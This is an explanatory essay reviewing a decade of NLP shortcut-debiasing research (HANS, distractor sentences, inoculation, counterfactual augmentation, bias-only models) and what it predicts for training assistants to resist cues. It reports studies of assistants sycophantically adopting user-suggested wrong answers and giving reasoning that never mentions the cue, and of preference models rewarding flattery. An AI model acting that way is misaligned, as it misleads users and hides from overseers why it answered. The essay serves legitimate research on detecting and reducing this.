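# What a decade of shortcut debiasing in language processing predicts for training assistants to ignore cues

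## Shortcuts, cues and what it means for a fix to transfer

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in a dataset but isn't what the task is about. If the word "not" turns up mostly in sentence pairs labeled "contradiction", a model can score well by looking for "not" while learning very little about contradiction. Its score holds up on test data from the same source as the training data but falls on data from elsewhere. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) puts the loss of accuracy at more than 20% for BERT-base, a widely used language model of the time.

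Researchers began documenting shortcuts in language datasets in earnest around 2017, and soon developed methods for training models not to rely on them. This work is usually called debiasing, where "bias" means a model's reliance on a shortcut, not social prejudice. Chat assistants have a similar weakness, in that they often change their answer because the prompt contains a cue, which is text that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it ("I think the answer is B"). Since 2024, several groups have trained assistants to ignore such cues. No developer can list every cue that users will write, so much of the value of this training depends on whether resistance to a few cues extends to the others. Debiasing researchers faced the same problem with shortcuts and have been testing their fixes for longer.

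### Two tasks and three datasets

Most of the debiasing work concerns natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", while "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

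The dogs come from the instructions given to the crowd workers who wrote the Stanford corpus, SNLI (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*). Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote one new caption for each of the three labels. About 2,500 people produced most of the 570,152 pairs this way. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used nearly the same procedure for MNLI (also called MultiNLI), which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Five genres appear only in the development and test data, so MNLI has a "matched" test on the training genres and a "mismatched" test on the other five.

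The other main task is extractive question answering, in which the model reads a passage and a question and marks the stretch of the passage that answers the question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 such questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage defines precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity".

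### How the shortcuts came to light

An inference label describes a relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A classifier that never sees the premise should therefore do about as well as one that always guesses the most common label. Two papers found that it can do much better. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, a classifier that looks only at which words and word pairs occur. From the hypothesis alone, it got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. On MNLI it got 53.9% on the matched test and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for guessing. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural sentence encoder on the hypothesis alone and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on both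 halves of MNLI. Their classifier beat the majority guess on six of ten inference datasets. On one of those six, a set of questions about semantic roles, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% from systems that could read both sentences.

The clues came from the workers' writing habits. People who have to write a false sentence quickly often negate something, so "nobody", "no" and "never" point to contradiction. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment, because replacing "dog" with "animal" is an easy way to write something true. Workers often wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose, and half of all SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the dogs example in the instructions contains several of these moves, and workers may well have learned them from it. No single word is much help in predicting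 the label, since even the most informative ones are fairly rare, but there are many such clues.

FastText lost little accuracy on the mismatched half of MNLI. New genres change the topics of the premises, but workers still write the hypotheses under the same instructions, so their habits carry over. A test set can therefore be out-of-distribution in topic and still share every shortcut with the training set.

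None of this proves that models with access to both sentences use the clues. To investigate, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. This gap is consistent with reliance on shortcuts, but the hard items may also be harder for other reasons.

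Question-answering models also learn shortcuts. Du and colleagues describe some that do little more than match words between the question and the passage, and others that learn where in the passage the answer usually appears. In a 2017 experiment that Gururangan and colleagues cite, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added simple misleading sentences to SQuAD passages, and the leading models' scores fell drastically.

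Shortcuts remain a problem with newer models and data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also score highly on inference data that language models wrote. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found that with every noun deleted from MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of its performance above chance and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. Part of that remainder may be legitimate, since the other words still carry some meaning, and part may come from test items the models saw in training, but it is still a lot to keep without any nouns.

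### HANS, a test built to catch one shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) guessed in advance which rules of thumb a model might learn from MNLI and wrote sentence pairs on which those rules give the wrong answer. A test of this kind is called a challenge set, and theirs is named HANS. It targets three rules, each a special case of the one above it in the table.

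| Heuristic | What a model using it assumes | Where it goes wrong | MNLI training pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any sentence made from its own words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
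| Constituent | The premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

A model would adopt such rules because they are right far more often than wrong in MNLI, as the last column shows. Even the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap rule are weaker evidence against it than their number suggests, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can handle those by adding a second crude rule about negation and keeping the first.

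For each of the three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails, then filled every template with 1,000 combinations of words, for a total of 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible, and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant grammatical pattern. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

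They then trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. BERT, the strongest, scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On the HANS pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the pairs where the heuristic is wrong, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, and the other three models mostly did worse. Guessing would give 50%, and a model that found the sentences too hard would score near that. To be wrong 96% of the time, a model has to follow something systematic. Human readers showed no such pattern. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with nearly equal accuracy on the two labels, and three linguists averaged 97%.

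BERT correctly handled about half of the examples with clauses after words like "if" and "unless", but it got every example wrong when the subject and object were swapped, such as inferring "The lawyer called the judge" from "The judge called the lawyer". Other experiments had already shown that BERT was good at telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data, which did little to teach the model to use that ability. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training set raised the scores sharply, though with limits that are better discussed alongside other work on training with counterexamples.

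The total score on HANS is easy to misread because half the pairs are entailments by construction, so a model that almost always answers "entailment" scores about 50%. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base with ordinary training scores 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS as a whole, which looks like guessing. On the non-entailed overlap pairs alone, it scores 9.5%, give or take about ten points. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7% of all HANS pairs.

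### Cues in assistants

The assistant version of the problem needs only one question, asked twice.

> Clean prompt: What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4
>
> Wrapped prompt: I think the answer is A. What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4

The terms "clean" and "wrapped" come from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), which uses a similar sum as an example. No current assistant would be misled by that example, but the effect is large on harder questions. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) measured it with GPT-3.5, which gave a particular wrong answer 12.5% of the time on clean prompts and 35.5% of the time when the user suggested that answer. The difference, 23 percentage points, is the biased reasoning rate (BRR). The BRR ratio is the BRR after training divided by the BRR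 before. In one example, a law question about a farmhouse that burned down, GPT-3.5 correctly answered C until the user opened with the remark "Through my experiences, I've found A usually holds." It then reasoned to A in six numbered steps without mentioning the remark.

Consistency training trains a model to behave on the wrapped prompt as it does on the clean one, so it needs no correct answers. BCT matches the output tokens, ACT the internal activations, AttCT the attention patterns, and RMCT the rate at which the model gives the cued answer.

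Cues and shortcuts both predict an answer without justifying it. But a cue is a piece of text that can be removed, which favours consistency training because the model's answer to the clean prompt shows what it would have said without the cue. Word overlap between a premise and its hypothesis can't be removed without changing the pair, which is one reason debiasing researchers had to work with labels, reweighted examples and second models. Chua and colleagues identify a limit to this advantage. Models also favour answers because of their position in a list, and that cue can't be removed because every list has an order.

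Shortcuts and cues also differ in what a model may lose by ignoring them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, point out that cues are sometimes right, and would count a fix as selective only if the model resists wrong cues and still follows correct ones. Overlap is usually a good guide in MNLI too, but an inference model loses nothing by ignoring it because it has the whole premise. An assistant that does not know the answer may have nothing better to go on than the user's suggestion.

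### Grades of transfer

"It generalises" can mean several things for a fix of this sort. The claims run from modest to ambitious.

| What is new in the test | Inference model trained against word overlap | Assistant trained against "I think the answer is A" |
|---|---|---|
| The questions; the cue is the same | Fresh sentence pairs from the templates used in training | Fresh exam questions with the same remark |
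| The wording or position of the cue | Overlap in a sentence structure absent from training | The suggestion in other words, or after the answer options |
| The type of cue | A different shortcut, such as "not" in the hypothesis | A wrong answer planted as the assistant's own earlier reply |
| The kind of failure | Errors with no shortcut behind them, such as trouble with misspelt words | Different answers to two paraphrases of one question |

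Each row removes something the model could have learned to rely on in training. A model that has learned to ignore one stock phrase will still pass a test with new questions. It will pass with new wordings and positions only if training taught it something general about users' suggestions. A planted reply or a black square next to an option isn't a user's suggestion, so resisting it requires a broader habit of discounting text that carries no evidence. Paraphrases require something different, because they contain no passage to ignore.

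Published tests do not always cover one row at a time. Chua and colleagues trained on one type of cue, a suggested answer, but in 64 paraphrases and at varying places in the prompt. They tested eight other types on new datasets, so those results span two or three rows at once. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question and then tested several wordings at four positions separately. "The trained cue" therefore covers a much wider range of prompts in the first study than in the second, so success on it means more in the first.

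Dividing cues into types also takes judgement. Asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer applies social pressure, as a suggestion does, but names no alternative. Few-shot examples (solved questions placed before the real one) with a wrong label closely resemble a suggestion because they present a certain option as correct, while a pattern of black squares makes no explicit claim. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) makes its own division into training cues and test-only cues, and includes a report of the model's previous answer among the test-only cues. An average over "held-out cues" depends heavily on how much those cues differ from the trained cue.

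### Removed, moved or hidden

Suppose a model gets 16% of the HANS counterexamples right before a fix and 80% after it. The obvious explanation is that the model no longer relies on word overlap and now compares meanings. If so, accuracy should stay high on the HANS pairs where entailment is correct, and tests for other shortcuts should show no new weakness. The first prediction is easy to check, and confirming it rules out a model that has just learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the words overlap. Such a model would get every counterexample right and every other HANS pair wrong.

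The reliance may instead have moved to another feature. Gururangan and colleagues noticed this risk when they considered removing the easy examples from SNLI. Removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" would leave "no" mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it would become a clue against contradiction. Similarly, an assistant that drifts towards answering D on every question will appear to resist any cue that names A, B or C. To detect such a move, a tester has to examine the feature that the reliance moved to. But as Du and colleagues observe, refining a dataset deals only with the biases that somebody has recognised. The same holds for challenge sets, so a model could pass all of them and still rely on a shortcut that nobody has identified.

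In the remaining case, the model still relies on the cue but the test no longer shows it. For example, a model may ignore a suggestion at the top of the prompt but still follow the same suggestion when it comes after the answer options. Reading the model's explanation is a poor way to detect this. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 cue-following answers by hand and found that for seven of their nine cue types, the reasoning never mentioned the cue. Newer reasoning models mention cues more often, but *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open-weight ones, found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint an average of 53.9% of the time for hints that appeal to a user's or expert's opinion and 35.5% for hints about an earlier answer. The network's internals provide more direct evidence. Gupta and colleagues traced the cue-induced errors that remained after consistency training and found that most still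 ran through the same few attention heads as before.

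## Training on counterexamples to a known shortcut

The most direct way to stop a model from using a shortcut is to add training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If high word overlap sometimes comes with the label "entailment" and sometimes doesn't, it no longer predicts the label, and the model has to use other features that do. The method requires no change to the model, but somebody has to know the shortcut and be able to produce the examples. It usually works on new examples built the same way. Improvement beyond those examples has varied enormously. In some cases there was almost none, and in others it extended to sentence structures that the added data never contained.

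### Distractor sentences in question answering

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wrote a program called AddSent that adds a misleading sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage. The program replaces some of the question's words with antonyms or with similar names and numbers, picks a false answer of the right type, and turns the result into a statement. Crowd workers then correct the grammar. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage gives the answer, John Elway, and the program adds "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The added sentence is irrelevant to the question but shares many of its words, and one of the leading models changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

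Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score (which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one) fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. AddSent is a harsh test because it tries several added sentences on each question and keeps the one that lowers the score most. Human readers also lost 13 points on it. When a single added sentence was chosen at random, humans lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen models still averaged about 47%. In the four models that Jia and Liang examined closely, when an added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time.

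Jia and Liang then retrained one model, BiDAF, on the original data plus a distractor for every training question. Its score on the AddSent test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, and it lost less than a point on ordinary questions. They also built a second test, with the distractor at the start of the passage and false answers from a different list, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". On this test the retrained model scored 39.2%, only about five points above the 34.3% scored by a model trained without distractors. They concluded that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence of the passage and to reject the names that AddSent usually supplies.

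In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) introduced AddSentDiverse, a program that inserts the distractor at a random point in the passage and draws the false answer from all the SQuAD answers of the same type. To measure the effect of placement alone, they trained a stronger model on four versions of this data that differed only in where the distractor went.

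| Distractor's place in training | F1, distractor at the end | F1, distractor at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.2 | 79.8 |
| End | 79.5 | 52.0 |
| Middle | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Random | 76.3 | 77.4 |

A model trained with the distractor at one end of the passage did well only when the distractor was at the same end in the test. Training with it in the middle worked nearly as well as random placement, perhaps because the middle is at no fixed distance from either end, which makes it harder to learn to ignore a sentence by its position. The list of false answers mattered less. A model trained with random placement but a fixed list lost about four points when the test used other names, while one trained with varied names lost almost nothing.

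With both kinds of variation, the model scored between 76% and 77.5% on all four distractor tests, while a model trained on plain AddSent data scored between 47% and 80%. The improvement came with a drop of about one point on ordinary SQuAD. The added examples made up a fifth of the training data in both cases, so the difference came from what the distractors looked like rather than their number.

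Wang and Bansal's tests varied the same two things as their training data, however. Every distractor was still an altered copy of the question with a false answer in it. In terms of the grades of transfer set out earlier, they showed robustness to new wordings and positions of one trained distractor, which is well short of robustness to misleading text in general. (Position matters for cues in assistants too, as a later section describes.)

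### Word overlap and the withheld templates

HANS allows a stricter test because some of its thirty sentence templates can be withheld from training. McCoy and colleagues first added 30,000 new pairs from all thirty templates to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then got essentially every HANS pair right, and its MNLI accuracy didn't fall. But it may have memorised the thirty templates, so the researchers repeated the training five times, each time withholding a different six templates and testing the model on those six.

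On the fifteen templates where the overlap heuristics are wrong, BERT's mean accuracy was 12% after training on MNLI alone and 56% after training on MNLI and the other templates. But on the fifteen where the heuristics are right, it fell from 98% to 73%. Accuracy rose on some individual templates and fell on others.

| Withheld template | Correct label | MNLI only | With other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|
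| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | Not entailed | 25% | 97% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailed | 100% | 0% |
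| "Unless the senators ran, ..." / "The senators ran" | Not entailed | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, ..." / "The banker ran" | Entailed | 100% | 3% |

The first two rows show genuine transfer. BERT had never seen a labelled example of a swapped subject and object, and it got all of them right. With passives, though, the added examples created a new shortcut in both runs. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives, the training data still contained the non-entailed ones, and BERT seems to have learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". When they withheld the non-entailed passives, it made the opposite mistake. Something similar happened with "unless" and "because", both withheld in the same run. BERT had tended to label whatever followed such a word as entailed, and after training it labelled nearly all of it as not entailed, whether or not that was correct.

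McCoy and colleagues also tried a word-overlap test that other researchers had built from comparatives, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Adding the full set of HANS-like examples to BERT's training raised its accuracy from 28% to 73% on the short non-entailed pairs but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones, and it remained perfect on the entailed pairs. They suggest that the gain was smaller on long pairs because most HANS sentences are short. The comparatives differ from the HANS examples in construction and vocabulary, and many are absurd, so 73% is good evidence of transfer, though most of the gain disappeared on longer sentences.

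In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) asked why transfer sometimes happens. BERT might lack the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires, in which case it would need training on each construction separately. Or, as McCoy and colleagues had suspected, it might have the knowledge but not apply it to inference, in which case a few examples of one construction should help with many others.

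"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" got its best results by swapping the subject and object of hypotheses from MNLI. For example, it changed "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" to "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and added the two sentences to the training data as a pair labeled not entailed. With 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT's accuracy on subject-object swaps in HANS rose from 19% to 100%. With 1,215 pairs, BERT also improved on constructions that the pairs did not target, from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on sentences with prepositional phrases. Adding MNLI pairs with shuffled words and random labels did not help.

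Every swapped pair carries the label "not entailed", so part of the improvement could come from a general drift towards that answer. Their full results make it possible to check. (The starting figures are averages over 100 training runs and differ from those of the single BERT model described earlier.)

| HANS heuristic | Accuracy where it is wrong | Accuracy where it is right | Mean of the two |
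|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 28% → 73% | 96% → 77% | 62% → 75% |
| Subsequence | 5% → 23% | 99% → 85% | 52% → 54% |
| Constituent | 13% → 18% | 99% → 97% | 56% → 57.5% |

For lexical overlap, the model got better at telling the two labels apart. For the subsequence heuristic, a loss on one label offset nearly all of the gain on the other, and results for the constituent heuristic hardly changed. Accuracy on passives fell overall, rising from 1% to 13% on the non-entailed examples but dropping from 100% to 67% on the entailed ones. Min and colleagues suspect that BERT doesn't represent passives well to begin with, so a few hundred examples have little to build on.

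A mixture of swapped sentences and passives, some of which were labelled as entailed, gave a better balance. With 405 examples, it reached 64% on the non-entailed overlap pairs and kept 92% on the entailed ones. Its overall HANS score of 65% was the highest of the versions Min and colleagues compared in detail, although they prefer the pure swap because it helped more on the pairs where overlap misleads. The mixture looks like the better choice if the aim is a model that can still use overlap when it is informative.

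### Inoculation

How many counterexamples a model needs can also indicate why it was failing. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models already trained on MNLI or SQuAD, trained them a little further on examples from a challenge set, and retested them on both the challenge set and the original data. They distinguished three outcomes. If the model does well on both, the original data probably lacked examples of that kind. If it doesn't improve on the challenge set, the weakness probably lies in the model. If it gets worse on the original data, what it learned from the challenge set conflicts with that data, perhaps because the challenge set has shortcuts of its own.

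Two of their challenge sets targeted familiar shortcuts by adding an empty phrase to MNLI hypotheses. One added "and true is true", which lowers the share of words the two sentences have in common. The other added "and false is not true", which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. On both sets, an inference model called ESIM needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap between its challenge score and its normal score, and it stayed accurate on MNLI. Further training barely helped with misspelt words.

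A model could close the gap on the overlap and negation sets after 100 examples and still rely on overlap and negation elsewhere. Every item in each set contains the same phrase, so the model could learn to disregard those particular words, as BiDAF learned to disregard the last sentence. Liu and colleagues tested on new items from the same set, which cannot rule this out. They did suspect shortcuts on other sets. ESIM closed the whole gap on a set of arithmetic problems after 100 examples, but its MNLI score dropped substantially, and they doubted that it had learned arithmetic. The set was so regular that three simple rules scored above 80% on it. On SQuAD with distractors, 400 examples closed more than 60% of BiDAF's gap, but its ordinary score dropped too, and Liu and colleagues suspected that it was exploiting the distractor's fixed place at the end.

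Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested whether inoculation teaches a model the skill or just the dataset. They generated many inference pairs from templates and controlled how the test pairs differed from the training pairs. The first skill they tested involved verbs like "lend" and "bake", where "I baked him a cake" entails "I baked a cake for him". A BERT model trained on MNLI labeled nearly every pair "entailment" and got only 2% of the contradictions right. After further training on the generated pairs, it got about 90%. The improvement carried over to verbs that weren't in the added examples, but it carried over less well to long, complicated sentences when the training sentences were simple.

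The second skill was comparing numbers, such as recognising that if a table has 3 apples on it, then it has more than 2. BERT could learn this by Liu and colleagues' criterion, since it did well on new sentences after about 10,000 examples, though its performance on MNLI fell somewhat. Rozen and colleagues then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 and on 200 to 299. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and appeared to have levelled off. The model had probably memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare. The original inoculation procedure would have missed this failure, even though a new range of numbers is a very mild change to the test.

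Inoculation can also make a model worse on the original data. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?*, a 2021 study of inference from tables, trained a model on 100 to 300 altered examples and found that it improved on altered test sets but got worse on unaltered ones.

### Editing examples to flip the label

All of these experiments begin with a shortcut that somebody has identified. In 2020 Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton tried an approach that seemed to avoid that requirement, known as counterfactually augmented data. They gave crowd workers existing SNLI pairs and asked them to change as little as possible while making a different label correct. Anything the worker leaves alone then appears under both labels. If a hypothesis contains "outdoors" before and after the edit, the word can't predict which label is right, even if nobody had noticed that it ever did. The method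 did reduce the clues in the hypothesis that give away the label on their own.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether counterfactual edits also produced better models. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, separately on the 8,300 pairs in Kaushik's dataset (1,700 originals plus the edits), on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. On MNLI, the edited data beat the originals alone but did no better than the same quantity of ordinary data, so the benefit came from having more data.

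On the test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the model trained on edited data did worse than the other two. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. This is plausible, because SNLI's writers had often used negation to contradict a premise. They also found fewer distinct four-word sequences in the edited data (about 42,500) than in the ordinary data (about 60,200), since an edited sentence mostly repeats its original.

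*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains the disappointing results with a small mathematical model. Suppose the label $y$ is either 1 or −1 and each example has two groups of features. The robust features $x_r$ are centred on $y\mu_r$ in all data. The spurious features $x_s$ are centred on $y\mu_s$ in the training data, but that relation may change elsewhere. A linear model fitted to the training data by least squares puts weight on both groups, because the data doesn't show which group is robust.

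Suppose we now add edited copies to the training data. An ideal edit shifts the robust features by $-2y\mu_r$, to the centre of the opposite class, and leaves $x_s$ unchanged. Each value of $x_s$ is then equally common with both labels in the combined data, so the fitted weight on $x_s$ is zero. Kaushik and colleagues hoped for this outcome, which doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features.

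A problem arises when workers edit only some of the robust features, $x_{r1}$, and leave the others, $x_{r2}$, unchanged. Then $x_{r2}$ is also equally common with both labels, so its weight goes to zero too. The model cannot distinguish a genuine feature that nobody edited from a spurious one. Joshi and He prove that if the edited features carry too little of the real information, the augmented model has a larger error than a model trained without any edits.

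In one example, the hypothesis says that two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" flips the label from entailment to contradiction, but because "two" is the same in both versions, a model can also learn that the number doesn't matter. A model that learns this will wrongly accept a hypothesis about three children.

They found the same pattern in real data. They sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half originals and half edits of a single type. The baseline was 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. "Lexical" edits replace a few words with others of the same grammatical kind, "insert" edits only add words, and "phrase" edits replace a short phrase.

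| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insert edits | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Each column gives accuracy on test examples made by one type of edit. Training on lexical or insert edits raised accuracy by about four points on the same type and lowered it on almost every other type, by as much as 14 points. Training on phrase edits did not lower accuracy on the other types on average. Joshi and He attribute this to the fact that replacing a phrase covers many of the changes that replacing a word does. Some of the smaller differences are no larger than the variation between runs, which was several points.

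Results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where the edits replaced only 683 of 9,427 training examples. Lexical edits improved results on every other edit type for which Joshi and He report them, for example from 61% to 71% on quantifiers. So training on one type of edit doesn't always hurt performance on the others. The damage may depend on how much ordinary data remains for the model to learn what else matters.

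*Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference* (2024) generated edited examples automatically, added a training objective that compares examples with one another, and scored 8 to 12 points higher on MNLI than a baseline trained only on the original pairs. Huang and colleagues also found an improvement over that kind of baseline, but it disappeared when they matched the amount of data.

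### Counterfactual pairs for preference models

Developers have since applied the idea to preference models, which score an assistant's responses as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers train assistants on these scores, so an assistant can learn whatever a preference model wrongly rewards. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features that a preference model might overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite responses to 100 queries to strengthen that feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. They then had people and preference models choose the better version. Their main measure, miscalibration, is how often the model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

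To correct the models, they selected training pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the losing response to include it, and trained on the new pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though the results behind that average differed considerably. Scores on a general benchmark for preference models barely changed.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
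|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the first two changes are clearly distinguishable from zero. The two increases are small and uncertain, but they have a plausible explanation. In every new pair the feature belongs to the losing response, so the simplest rule to learn is to mark it down. That rule is a good one for jargon, which the models favored far more than people did. For lists, the models' preferences were already fairly close to people's, and they already favored agreement with the user slightly less than people did. Training pushed them past the human preference in both cases. The same one-sidedness lowered BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs in Min and colleagues' experiment.

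Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained one model against length, jargon and vagueness together, and it improved on all three by about as much as separate training had achieved, or a little less. They did not test whether training against some features changes how a model responds to a feature left out of training, which would be the most useful evidence about held-out cues.

### How far variety goes

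The best evidence that variety itself helps comes from comparisons that hold the amount of data fixed, such as Wang and Bansal's placement experiment. Joshi and He also kept the size of the training set constant and found that increasing the number of edit types in it raised accuracy on MNLI. For assistants, the obvious counterpart is to paraphrase a cue and vary its position, as Chua and colleagues did.

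Variety can't be the whole explanation, though. Min and colleagues used a single transformation and a few hundred examples, and BERT improved on relative clauses. Rozen and colleagues used 20,000 examples, and BERT still couldn't generalize from numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties. The difference is probably due to what BERT could already do. It had learned from ordinary text who does what to whom in a sentence, so training only had to get it to use that knowledge, but it had no general method for comparing numbers. By this reasoning, an assistant that answers correctly on the clean prompt is closer to the relative-clause case, because it already has the ability it needs and only has to keep using it when a cue appears. That is a reason for some optimism about consistency training, although the results on passives show that a model can also respond to counterexamples by adopting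 a new crude rule.

Someone also has to choose what to vary. Wang and Bansal randomised position and names because Jia and Liang had shown that those two mattered. If Wang and Bansal's model had also learned a third regularity in how AddSent builds its sentences, none of their four tests would have revealed it, since all four use sentences built that way. Testing on withheld HANS templates has the same limitation, because every withheld template still belongs to one of the same three heuristics.

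Counterfactual editing was supposed to escape this limit, and in Joshi and He's equations it does if the edits change everything that matters to the label. But human editors have habits, and Joshi and He found that the crowdsourced edits strengthened both the overlap and the negation shortcuts in SNLI. Nobody intended this, and they could detect it only because earlier researchers had described those two shortcuts. The usual check for undescribed shortcuts is accuracy on a dataset from another source, but testing on MNLI can't expose writing habits common to both datasets.

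## Debiasing with a second model that captures the shortcut

Most datasets already contain some counterexamples, so researchers may not need to write new ones. MNLI's exceptions to the lexical overlap rule have little effect on ordinary training because they are only 261 of about 392,000 pairs. Another family of debiasing methods leaves the data unchanged and gives such examples more influence on training.

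To find counterexamples to a shortcut, researchers train a second model, limited so that it can do little except use the shortcut. The shortcut alone is enough to answer the examples this bias-only model gets confidently right, and the examples it gets confidently wrong are the counterexamples. Researchers use the bias-only model to guide the main model's training, then discard it and test the main model alone.

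*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used a linear classifier as the second model for the word-overlap shortcut that HANS targets. The classifier uses five features of a sentence pair, such as whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) used similar features for word overlap. For the clues that Gururangan and colleagues had found in SNLI and MNLI, it used a classifier given only the hypothesis.

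### Reweighting and product of experts

Suppose that for some training example the bias-only model gives each label $c$ the probability $b_c$, the main model gives it $p_c$, and the correct label is $y$. Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_y$. Reweighting multiplies that loss by the probability that the bias-only model gave to the wrong labels:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)\log p_y$$

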